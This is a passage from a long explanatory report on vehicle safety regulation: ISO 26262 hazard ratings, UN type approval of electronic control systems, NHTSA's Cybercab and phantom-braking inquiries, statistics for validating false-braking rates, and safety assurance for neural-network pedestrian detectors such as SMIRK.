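The same incidents also provide evidence about controllability. A C3 rating implies that fewer than 90 percent of drivers could avoid harm. If exactly 90 percent could have done so in the Pilots, the chance of 106 incidents without a crash would have been $0.9^{106}$, or about 1 in 70,000. Those incidents were therefore almost certainly easier to handle than a C3 rating implies. The Volpe rating could still be right, because it applies to the worst common situation, and much of the Pilots' braking may have been brief or happened in light traffic. But the calculation suggests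 that regulators could use complaint files to check ratings that now depend mostly on opinion.

### How much the ratings depend on who makes them

The Volpe analysts disagreed about how well a driver could control unintended acceleration caused by the braking system in a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic on a moderate bend. They agreed on severity and exposure, but one rated controllability C2 and another C3, a difference that changes the hazard's level by one. They recorded the hazard as level C and noted that they had not reached consensus. If two specialists working on the same study can differ by a level, two companies may well do so too, and a company has a financial reason to prefer the lower level.

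Exposure depends on where people drive. The analysts included wet and snow-covered roads. They considered icy roads but left them out, because they would have rated ice E1, a very low probability, and other situations would have given a higher level. E1 may be fair for the United States as a whole, but a driver in northern Sweden may spend well over 1 percent of the year's driving on ice, which would be E3. With S3 and C3, that raises the level for a failure of stability control from B to C.

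The rating also depends on what else the analysts assume is working. The braking study rated unintended turning B partly because the driver would still have the steering. A study of the steering could rate the same hazard higher, because the driver might have lost that control. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, combined the studies of brakes and steering with one of a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. They found that the ratings of some hazards changed with the malfunction or the degree of automation. The ratings should change in this way, since a driver who is not paying attention can't correct much. But this means a carmaker cannot simply reuse an old braking system, with its old rating, in a car that drives itself.

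Van Eikema Hommes recommended experiments to better support the exposure and controllability ratings, and a precise definition of "unreasonable risk". The second recommendation is more fundamental. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in a given context, which an engineer cannot measure. Becker and colleagues explained that, in practice, developers deal with unreasonable risk by following the standard's recommendations, and the industry accepts the remaining risk. This reasoning is close to circular, because a system counts as safe enough when its developers have followed the standard's recommendations for making it safe enough.

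### A voluntary standard without a control group

ISO 26262 is voluntary in the United States. Carmakers commonly write it into their contracts with suppliers, but NHTSA cannot fail a car because its maker ignored it. A US military standard, by contrast, is compulsory for the design of military vehicles. In 2018, Becker and colleagues noted that many braking and steering systems then in use predated ISO 26262, including some that newer driver-assistance systems built to the standard relied on. ISO issued a second edition that year and has since begun work on a third.

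There is little direct evidence that the standard reduces crashes, and more would be hard to collect. No public record shows which braking systems a maker developed to level D, or how well, so nobody can compare models as NHTSA did for stability control. Carmakers also adopted the standard gradually, while changing nearly everything else about their electronics. And faults of this kind cause so few crashes that even a large reduction in them would barely change the total.

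Recalls would be a more promising measure. If makers had to report each braking system's safety level, the number of cars and the hours driven, a regulator could compare the number of confirmed cases of unwanted braking with the target, as is roughly possible with the Pilot figures. Makers already have most of the information they would need to report.

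## What does an approval authority check before a car is sold?

American carmakers are not legally required to follow ISO 26262, but countries that apply the United Nations (UN) vehicle regulations require some of the same work before a car can be sold. Several of those regulations have an annex on complex electronic vehicle control systems. These are systems in which one electronic function can override another function or the driver. *Uniform Provisions Concerning the Approval of Vehicles* (2004), a UN draft of the steering rule, already included such an annex.

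*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering functions that keep a car in its lane, change lanes at the driver's command or swerve to avoid a collision. Its main text sets the performance a car must achieve. An annex specifies what the maker must disclose about the electronics and how the authority's test body, called the technical service, must check it.

### What the maker hands over

The maker of a lane-keeping system, for example, must explain in simple terms each thing the system controls and how. It must list every input, which might include the camera's measurement of the lane and the driver's force on the steering wheel, and the range over which each works. It must also list every output and the system's range of control over each, and state the physical limits beyond which the system can no longer keep control.

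Diagrams show the components, how they connect and, where it matters for safety, which signals take priority on a shared data line. Each unit has an identifier showing its hardware and software version.

For the software, the maker explains the outline architecture, names the design methods and tools, and shows evidence of how its engineers arrived at the system's logic. The annex does not require source code and requires the documentation to be brief, so an assessor has far less material than Barr's team spent 18 months reading.

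The maker must also explain what happens when something fails. The system might carry on with reduced performance, switch to a back-up or shut the function off. If it carries on, the maker must state which faults this applies to and how much performance is left. The car must warn the driver for as long as the fault lasts, unless the driver switches the system off.

The detailed failure analysis stays with the maker. It shows how the system would behave after any single hazard or fault that affects safety or control of the car. The maker must open it for inspection at approval and keep it for ten years after production ends. This protects trade secrets, but the authority's archive lacks the document that would be most useful after a crash.

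The annex also covers systems that are working without a fault, but there it relies more on the maker's word. The maker signs a statement that its strategy will not compromise safe operation under those conditions. The technical service must assess whether the documents support this, but the annex gives it no method for deciding whether, for example, a lane-keeping system disengages too early when a road marking is worn.

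### What the technical service tests

The technical service first picks some of the functions the maker has declared and tests them with everything working. For a complex system, the tests must include a case in which one function overrides another. The annex does not specify how many functions to pick.

UN Regulation 152 sets performance tests for emergency braking in cars. In its original version, the test car drives towards a stationary car at 20, 42 and 60 km/h, and towards a dummy of a six-year-old child that crosses the road at 5 km/h. The technical service may add other speeds, so a maker that tunes the system only for the listed ones risks failing. The tests take place in good daylight, whereas the American tests include some in the dark. The regulation also advises against testing towards a low sun.

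The assessor then chooses some hazards and faults and follows them through the maker's analysis, so the maker can't prepare only the cases it knows it will pass. For example, if a camera stops detecting the lane markings halfway round a bend, the maker's file should show how the system detects the problem, what it does with the steering, how it warns the driver and which test confirmed all this. If any of this is missing, the assessor has found a gap that track tests might not reveal.

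Finally, the technical service simulates a fault by feeding in the signals that a broken unit would produce. As in the Volpe scenarios, a false but believable signal can be a tougher test than a severed wire. The technical service must also check whether the driver can still control the car and understands what has happened.

However, the technical service has to do this for only one unit, and the annex forbids it to check several failing at once. A system with 20 units could therefore be approved with 19 of them untested in this way, and nobody outside the company would have tried any of the 190 possible pairs of failed units. Leaving out pairs is defensible because two independent faults rarely occur at the same moment and testing every pair would take a long time, but it is less so when the first fault is latent and may go unnoticed for months.

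The result can also depend on how the maker divides the system into units. NASA worried about two simultaneous faults in the Camry's pedal sensors. Under an annex like this one, the faults would count as one failed unit if the maker had listed the pedal assembly as a single unit, but as two if it had listed each sensor separately.

The technical service reports its findings to the approval authority on a form that covers the safety concept, the software architecture and the test results. One person signs for the technical service and another for the authority, even if both belong to the same organisation.

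### From reading documents to auditing a method

The annex used to demand less. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), which dealt with emergency braking on lorries and buses, contained an older version of the same documentation rules. Several changes of wording between the two made a practical difference:

| Subject | Emergency braking, 2012 | Steering, 2018 |
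|---|---|---|
| Evidence of how engineers developed the logic | Maker shows it "if required" | Maker must show it |
| Scope of the failure analysis | Specified faults | Any individual hazard or fault |
| Role of the technical service | May inspect the analysis | Must audit how the maker applied it |
| Keeping the analysis | No period given | Ten years after production ends |

Under the 2012 wording, a maker could satisfy the documentation rules with a good description of its system and a failure analysis that nobody inspected. The 2018 version requires the technical service to inspect a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, which considers how the system interacts with others, and an analysis of the system itself, using a method such as fault tree analysis. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a dangerous event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The technical service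 also inspects the maker's validation plans and results, and assesses whether the maker followed its declared development process.

The requirement to consider interactions is an improvement. Lane keeping and stability control can both change a car's direction, so they may conflict even if each works correctly by itself.

The European Commission proposed the audit in November 2016, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to Regulation No. 79* (2016). After comments from the Netherlands and OICA, the international association of carmakers, an informal group reworked the text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulation 79* (2017) describes the group's aim as making the annex suitable for more automated steering systems. The new version took effect in October 2018, and from September 2019 countries no longer had to accept new approvals under the old one. OICA objected that this was too soon for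 vehicles already in development. The same duty to assess the documents and the development process was later added to the car-braking regulation.

The quality of this kind of audit depends on the auditor, because the annex sets no minimum for the number of hazards to check or the time to spend on them. Even a hurried auditor could comply. As with ISO 26262, a maker can also follow a sound process and still choose a poor threshold.

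### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), each country's approval authority designates technical services and decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw an approval. In practice, the technical services make much of the judgement. A United Nations paper on interpreting the regulations notes that they interpret the text every day, although the authorities bear the ultimate responsibility.

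The carmaker normally chooses a technical service from those the authority has designated, and pays its fees. It can also choose the country in which to apply. Under the 1958 agreement behind the UN regulations, a country that applies a regulation must accept approvals that other countries have granted under the latest version of that regulation (United Nations, 1959). This saves carmakers from repeating the same test in dozens of countries. But a strict technical service can lose business to a lenient one, and a car approved by the most lenient authority can be sold in every other country that applies the same regulations.

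For some rules, the maker can do the testing itself. The 2018 law's *List of Annexes* includes an annex on the acts for which an authority may designate a manufacturer's in-house laboratory as a technical service. There are reasonable arguments for this, since the maker has the best equipment and knows the car, and a simple measurement should give the same result whoever takes it. These arguments are much weaker for an audit of electronics, where the outcome depends on which questions the assessor thinks to ask.

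Because of the conflict of interest, the law now also requires checks on the examiners and on cars already on sale. Assessors visit a technical service's premises before it is designated and periodically afterwards. Each country must also check that vehicles on the market comply with the rules and are not dangerous, which is called market surveillance. It must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, so a country with two million registrations must run at least 50. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.

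Europe has added something like the American practice of buying cars already on the market and testing them. But fifty tests a year is not many, especially since they have to cover everything from exhaust gases to brakes.

### Taking the test onto the road

In 2015, American regulators found that a carmaker's engine software performed differently in approval tests than on the road. The finding exposed a weakness in any approval that depends on a fixed laboratory procedure and was one of the main reasons for the 2018 law.

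From September 2017, the European Union also required new car types to meet a limit for nitrogen oxides on public roads, with portable instruments measuring the exhaust in ordinary traffic. Makers had to give authorities a fuller account of how their software controlled emissions. A road test is harder to prepare for than a laboratory test, and harder to repeat, because the traffic, temperature and hills vary. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for the uncertainty of the portable instruments.

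Road tests are better suited to checking engine emissions than stability control. An engine produces exhaust all the time, so a 90-minute drive with one reading a second gives 5,400 readings. Stability control might not act once in that time, and testers can't stage a skid in public traffic. Road tests are more useful for lane keeping, which works continuously, but they can still miss a rare error. If a driver-assistance system brakes without cause once every 10,000 km on average, a 100 km test drive has about a 1 percent chance of catching the fault, and 50 such drives together have about a 40 percent chance.

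In market surveillance, the authority can choose a car from a showroom or a customer's driveway, so the maker cannot prepare a special vehicle for the test. But if the authority repeats the approval manoeuvre, it learns only whether production cars match the approved one, not whether they behave well in other situations.

### Software that changes after approval

When makers could change a car's software only in a workshop, the approved version usually stayed in the car for years. They can now send a new version to a million cars overnight. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, is meant to stop such an update from making an approved car unapproved without anyone noticing.

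Under the regulation, the authority or its technical service first audits how the maker manages software updates and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker must be able to tell which software each car has, protect updates against tampering and make sure that a failed update does not leave the car unsafe. Before each release, it must determine whether the update affects any type-approved system and, if so, go back to the authority. Under the car-braking regulation, for instance, the authority can extend the approval if it sees no adverse effect, or demand further tests first.

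The same procedure applies to software trained on examples. According to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn while customers are driving. If engineers retrain a system, they create a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment and a controlled release.

The maker makes the first decision about whether an update matters, and this is the weak point. The steering annex requires a new software identification only if a change alters a unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". An update might, for example, make lane keeping wait slightly longer before it corrects a drift. If the car still got the same results in every approval test, the maker could argue that nothing relevant had changed, even though every car in the fleet would steer differently. An authority could catch a bad decision by auditing the maker's records, but probably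 only after the update had gone out.

Reviewing every update in advance would be safer in one respect, but it would delay repairs. If a maker finds that its cars brake for shadows, the cars will keep doing so while the fix is under review. Auditing the maker's procedure and reserving individual review for important changes is a sensible compromise, as long as the authority also checks some of the changes the maker called unimportant.

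### The Cybercab

In the United States, a carmaker doesn't have to show anyone such a file before it sells a car. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable federal standards. The agency opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the investigation as an audit query into the process and technical data behind the certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

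A week later the agency sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand with 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. Incomplete or untruthful answers could cost Tesla up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). NHTSA asked how Tesla had established that the car met each standard, whether by physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis. A European technical service would normally have had that information before the car carried any passengers.

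One request concerned the federal brake standard, which requires a foot control that activates the service brakes. The agency also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, the certified car would differ from the one it put on the road. A separate rule against disabling required safety equipment could then apply, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

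Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. The argument has some merit, since a brake pedal is of little use without a driver, and NHTSA itself proposed in June 2026 to drop the pedal requirement for automated vehicles. But the proposal also counts against Tesla, because the agency would have had less reason to change the rule if it already exempted such cars. NHTSA insists that the existing standards remain in force until it has rewritten them.

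Tesla could have asked for an exemption, which allows a maker to deploy up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year. NHTSA closed an earlier inquiry into self-certification by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in August 2025, and Zoox began commercial service under an exemption in July 2026, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit*.

The UN regulations also assumed a driver, but under them an authority cannot approve the car until the rule changes. In January 2026, a UN working party sent forward an amendment to the steering regulation that would let authorities approve automated vehicles without manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A drawback of type approval is that a maker with a safe design must wait for a committee. Under self-certification, the maker can start at once, but the public bears more of the risk if the maker is wrong.

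Tesla replied to NHTSA by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public version of its answer is a single sentence stating that the entire file is confidential business information. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that the only substantial document still public was a 30-page guide for emergency services. The agency's chief counsel can accept the request for secrecy or require Tesla to publish a version. The public would not necessarily have learned more under type approval, because the maker's file goes to the technical service under the UN annex, which makes no provision for publishing it.

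By early November, NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard. The questions reported so far concern controls, mirrors, turn signals, top speed, and where and when the car may operate. Tesla could answer all of them without explaining how the car recognises a pedestrian.

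## What if nothing is broken and the decision is still wrong?

Suppose a car is on a sunny motorway with cruise control on and an empty lane ahead. It reaches a band of shadow and loses 15 mph in two seconds. The driver presses the accelerator and the car speeds up again. More than a thousand Tesla owners sent NHTSA complaints of roughly this kind, according to the agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). The car in this example brakes at about 0.34 g, well above the 0.2 g threshold that some makers use for unintended deceleration, yet every part of it may be working properly.

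ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case. Its first edition applies only to hazards caused by malfunctions, according to the scope statement published by the British standards body BSI. The statement excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as built, and gives adaptive cruise control as an example.

### Insufficiencies and triggers

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fills this gap. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". Some are in the specification. For example, engineers might specify that a car must brake for any large metal object in its lane and forget the steel plates that road crews lay over trenches. Others are in performance, where the specification is right but the camera or the program can't reliably tell a dark shadow from a dark car.

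An insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, such as a low sun or a guardrail on a bend. Engineers therefore look for combinations of a weakness and a situation, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Following a lorry on a clear day | Harmless scenes missing from the test plan |
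| **Hazardous** | Braking for an overpass shadow, after the first reports | The same shadow, before the first reports |

The aim is to shrink the bottom row. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an industry association for testing standards, the maker must prove that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and that unknown unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. BSI's *Driving safety forward* describes separate activities for known and unknown scenarios. Verification tests the triggering conditions engineers have identified, and validation covers enough of the intended operating environment to discover new ones.

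For emergency braking, engineers first specify what the car should brake for and at what speeds. They then identify the hazards, mainly that a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Next, they set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. ISO places this step before the search for triggering conditions. The manufacturer chooses the threshold, which might be fewer than one unnecessary hard braking per million kilometres.

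The engineers then review the sensors. Bridges and metal plates reflect radar strongly, and cameras work poorly in glare and darkness. The engineers can program the car to brake only if both sensors detect an obstacle, but then it won't brake for a pedestrian whom only one detects. They therefore have to return to an earlier step after each such change.

### The price of a threshold

To illustrate this trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the program scores each scene by how much it resembles an imminent collision and brakes if the score passes a threshold. Harmless scenes score 0 on average and real emergencies score 6. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a million kilometres, the car meets a million harmless scenes and two emergencies.

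| Threshold | Emergencies missed | False braking per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.3% | 32 |
| 4.5 | 6.7% | 3.4 |
| 5.0 | 16% | 0.3 |

At a threshold of 4, the program mistakes only one harmless scene in 30,000 for an emergency, but harmless scenes are so common that the car brakes needlessly 16 times for every time it brakes in a real emergency. Raising the threshold to 5 makes false braking about 110 times rarer but misses seven times as many emergencies. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Better sensing can reduce both kinds of error. If it raised the average emergency score to 7, a threshold of 5 would miss only 2.3 percent of emergencies.

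The program can also wait for more evidence, but only at low speed. At 40 km/h, a car can stop on dry asphalt in about 7 m. To swerve by a car's width instead, a driver would have to start about 12 m away, based on the 1.07 seconds that the stability-control test allows for moving 1.83 m sideways. The computer can therefore wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop the car in time. At 80 km/h, stopping takes 28 m and swerving 24 m, so the computer must brake while a driver who is about to swerve could still avoid the obstacle. Few drivers steer as hard as the test machine, so this problem usually begins at a higher speed than these figures suggest, but it explains why carmakers resist requirements for braking at high speed.

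### Standard 127

The American emergency-braking standard, No. 127, tests far more thoroughly for missed braking than for false braking. It has two false-activation tests, both at 50 mph: the car drives over a steel trench plate in one and between two parked cars in the other. The car fails if the automatic system adds 0.25 g or more of braking. Both scenes are sensible choices because they are common and can fool a radar, but neither includes a shadow, an overpass or a guardrail on a bend. A maker that tuned its system for these two scenes would learn little about how the system behaves elsewhere.

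NHTSA issued the standard in May 2024, and carmakers petitioned for changes the next month. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and rejected most of the other requests. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. The law firm Nelson Mullins reports that the court paused the case that February at the government's request. The case was still pending in November 2026.

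The standard and its 2029 deadline remain law. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposed delay, despite its title. The delay would also apply to small manufacturers, which now have until 2030 to comply. The agency is taking comments for 60 days after publication and has asked for data on false braking and its risks. It also proposes a way to check that the system detects its own malfunctions and warns the driver.

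The Alliance says the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. NHTSA had estimated that each year the rule would save at least 360 lives and cost $354 million. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

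Nearly all new American cars already have emergency braking, but only because of a voluntary pledge with a much easier test. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, explains that a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better, but having the feature is little evidence that a car can avoid a collision at 62 mph. The pledge's braking tests also do not cover false activations.

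### What owners reported

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into false emergency braking in about 1.7 million Hondas. In April 2024 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage required before it can demand a recall, and widened it to about 3 million CR-Vs and Accords. By then NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints from owners. Those complaints and Honda's own reports, with duplicates removed, included 47 alleged crashes and 93 injury incidents. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine, reports 2,876 complaints, which is evidently the combined total from owners and Honda.

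Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limitations. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. The dealers may have been right that no part had failed, but a workshop that looks only for broken parts will return such a car unchanged.

The current status of the larger inquiry is unclear. In *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), NHTSA opened another engineering analysis, into about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) lists 475 reports and three alleged crashes in that case, and shows it as still pending in December 2025, with no recall.

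Some owners also sued, but in 2026 a California jury found for Honda in a class action over the CR-V and Accord, according to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*. Honda argued that no such system can be perfect, that an imperfect one still prevents collisions, and that the owner's manual lists its limitations. These points are sound, but they would excuse almost any rate of false braking. Judging whether a system is defective requires knowing how often it brakes falsely, which the manual doesn't state.

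The Tesla inquiry concerned cruise control and the features built on it, not emergency braking, which is a separate function in those cars. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 and gathered about 25,900 unique reports, none of which described a crash. The complaints began to climb in November 2021, a few months after Tesla stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone, and NHTSA saw signs of that change in the data. Tesla sent out software updates in February and March 2022 aimed at the problem. Complaints to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, although publicity had inflated the earlier numbers.

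NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without a recall, citing the low hazard to drivers. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

If crashes had made up the same share of Tesla's reports as of Honda's, there would have been about 420. The two files are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore, and the strength of the braking probably explains much of it. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds comes about 7 m closer to a following car whose driver does not react. With full emergency braking, it comes about 18 m closer in the same time. The Tesla drivers could also cancel the braking with the accelerator, and usually did.

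### What three million kilometres can show

A maker would like to find such problems before selling the car, and the obvious way is to drive a long distance and count. If false braking happens at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $d$ kilometres is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda d}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean drive, set this chance to 5 percent and solve:

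$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{d} \approx \frac{3}{d}$$

Zero events in 3 million km therefore support, at 95 percent confidence, a rate below one per million km. If the true rate were one per million, only one test programme in 20 would record no events over that distance. A single event would raise the limit to about 1.6 per million, and the maker would then need 4.7 million km in total, with no second event, to make the original claim.

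The Honda figures show how little that is. If 3 million cars each drove 60,000 km in the period, they covered 180 billion km, and owners reported one false braking per 63 million km. Even if owners reported only one event in ten, a 3-million-km test would have had a 38 percent chance of catching a false braking. The alleged crashes are rarer, at one per 3.8 billion km. To demonstrate a rate that low before sale, a maker would have to drive more than 11 billion km without such a crash.

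The formula also assumes that the test drives resemble customers' driving. Three million kilometres around Phoenix are weak evidence about Scottish winters.

Above all, the result applies to the software version that was tested. If engineers then change how the program recognises obstacles and drive another 500,000 km without an event, the new version's own record supports only the claim that its rate is below six events per million km. The old evidence still counts only to the extent that engineers can show the change did not affect the relevant behaviour, which is harder if the program learned that behaviour from examples. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) lists re-validation after each over-the-air update as a recurring problem.

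Engineers can recover some of the loss by replaying recorded sensor data through the new program. This works quite well for false braking, because the recording contains everything the program would have received up to the moment it decided to brake. Replay works less well after a sensor change, and it cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had behaved differently.

### Crashes prevented

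Customers collectively drive distances that carmakers can't cover in testing. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that emergency braking reduced crashes in which a car hit the one ahead by 49.1 percent, and reduced crashes of this type with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3 percent. The overall reduction rose from 44 percent with older versions of the system to 53 percent with newer ones. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, which covers an earlier PARTS analysis, reports a similar rise, from 46 to 52 percent.

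The method resembles the comparison of crash types that NHTSA used for stability control. The analysts knew whether each car had left the factory with emergency braking, but not whether the braking system was switched on. Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so the estimate is for the combined effect of both.

General Motors and the University of Michigan studied more than 700,000 police-reported crashes of GM vehicles from 2020 to 2024 and found 57 percent fewer injury crashes with emergency braking, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). The agreement with the PARTS findings is reassuring, although GM also contributed data to PARTS.

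Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists is much less effective. PARTS estimated that it reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5 percent. The estimate for fatal and serious crashes was 10 percent, but there were too few cases for that result to be statistically significant.

These figures are almost no use for measuring false braking, because they count cars that hit the one ahead, and a car that brakes for no reason is usually the one that gets hit. Where a study uses struck cars as its comparison group, extra crashes from false braking would make the feature look better.

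The distortion is probably small. Suppose one in 200 cars without emergency braking hits the car ahead each year. Among 3 million cars, that is 15,000 crashes, and emergency braking that reduced them by 49 percent would prevent about 7,350 a year. The Honda file has 47 alleged crashes over several years. Even if the true number were 20 times higher, the system would prevent far more crashes than it caused. But a large net benefit does not mean the maker chose the best threshold, since another setting or a better sensor might have prevented as many crashes with fewer false alarms.

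### Estimating what nobody has seen

Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios, but a maker can estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose it runs a new program silently in customers' cars, so that the program records when it would have braked but cannot touch the brakes. In 10 million km it logs 200 false activations, or one per 50,000 km. Engineers sort them by cause and find six causes that appear only once. A standard estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next activation will have a new cause at

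$$\frac{\text{causes seen once}}{\text{all activations}} = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%$$

If the engineers then fixed every known cause perfectly, unknown ones would still make the car brake falsely about once per 1.7 million km, which just meets a target of one per million km. But the estimate is based on six cases and depends on how people sorted them by cause, since two shadows could count as one cause or two. It also holds only if the fixes introduce no new errors and the roads stay the same.

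This kind of argument is reasonably convincing for frequent, mild false braking, because a large fleet produces enough examples to count. It is much weaker for missed emergencies, because they are rare and, if the driver brakes in time, the program's failure to react may look like a correct decision not to intervene. For events as rare as the alleged Honda crashes, no realistic amount of testing before sale is enough.

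A manufacturer can also reduce the harm from mistakes it doesn't know about. It can design the car to brake briefly and gently at first while the sensors gather more evidence, or let the driver cancel the braking with the accelerator. In a real emergency, though, gentle initial braking lengthens the stopping distance, and a panicking driver may cancel the braking by pressing the wrong pedal.

After the sale, the maker has to keep monitoring for false activations, and it needs to know how many occur per kilometre, including those that owners never report. Cars with a data connection could supply this figure. Regulators would need it too if they were to limit false braking in ordinary traffic, for which Standard 127 currently sets no limit.

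## What changes when the behaviour is learned from data?

ISO 26262 relies on reviewers being able to trace a requirement to a piece of code and then to a test. For instance, the requirement that stability control should ignore small errors becomes a line that compares the yaw-rate error with a threshold, and a tester can try values on either side of it. Reviewers can't trace software trained on examples in this way. "Detect a pedestrian" is a good requirement, but no line of code in a neural network corresponds to it.

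A neural network is made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The first layer's inputs are pixel values, and later layers take the outputs of earlier units. Training starts with arbitrary values for $w$ and $b$ and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the errors on labelled example images. The pedestrian detector described below has about 7.5 million of these numbers in 191 layers. A reviewer could read them all, but the effect of each one depends on the others, so the practical way to learn what the network does with an image is to run it.

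Test coverage also becomes much less informative, because a network executes almost the same instructions for every image. A single photograph of an empty road can exercise nearly all the code. Testing every input is even less feasible than for ordinary code, because the number of different images that the detector's 752 × 480-pixel colour camera could produce has about 2.6 million digits.

### From code to data

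ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their wrong judgements, and leaves hazard analysis to those older standards. ISO acknowledged that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so each project must make its own argument that its system is acceptably safe. The document does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks, and ISO already lists it for revision.

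The main change is that engineers write requirements for the data, much as they used to for the code. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a shift in focus from the implementation to the data and tools. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the requirements should also draw on weaknesses that are found after the system is in use.

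*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. Engineers first decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must meet and translate them into measurable targets. They then specify and collect the data, train the network, verify it on data that had no influence on the training, and test it in the complete system. Each stage ends with a written argument, and these arguments and their evidence together form the safety case.

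The training data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. The training images should come from the same model of camera that the finished system uses, and a camera that works around the clock needs images from both day and night.

### A detector that has never left the simulator

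In the fullest public example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They published everything, including the code, the images and all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS requires.

SMIRK's radar detects an object, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the monitor, checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few hand-written rules then reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, before the car brakes at full force. The system is meant only for a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

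The team generated its images by placing each of eight human figures in 616 scenarios that varied the figure's speed, direction and distance. It added 100 scenarios with cones, cubes and other shapes that should not trigger braking. The developers used three figures for training and two for their own tests. A separate team verified the detector with the other three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker). This test was fairly strict because these figures were not in the training data.

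| Measure, as a share of images or sequences | Required | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
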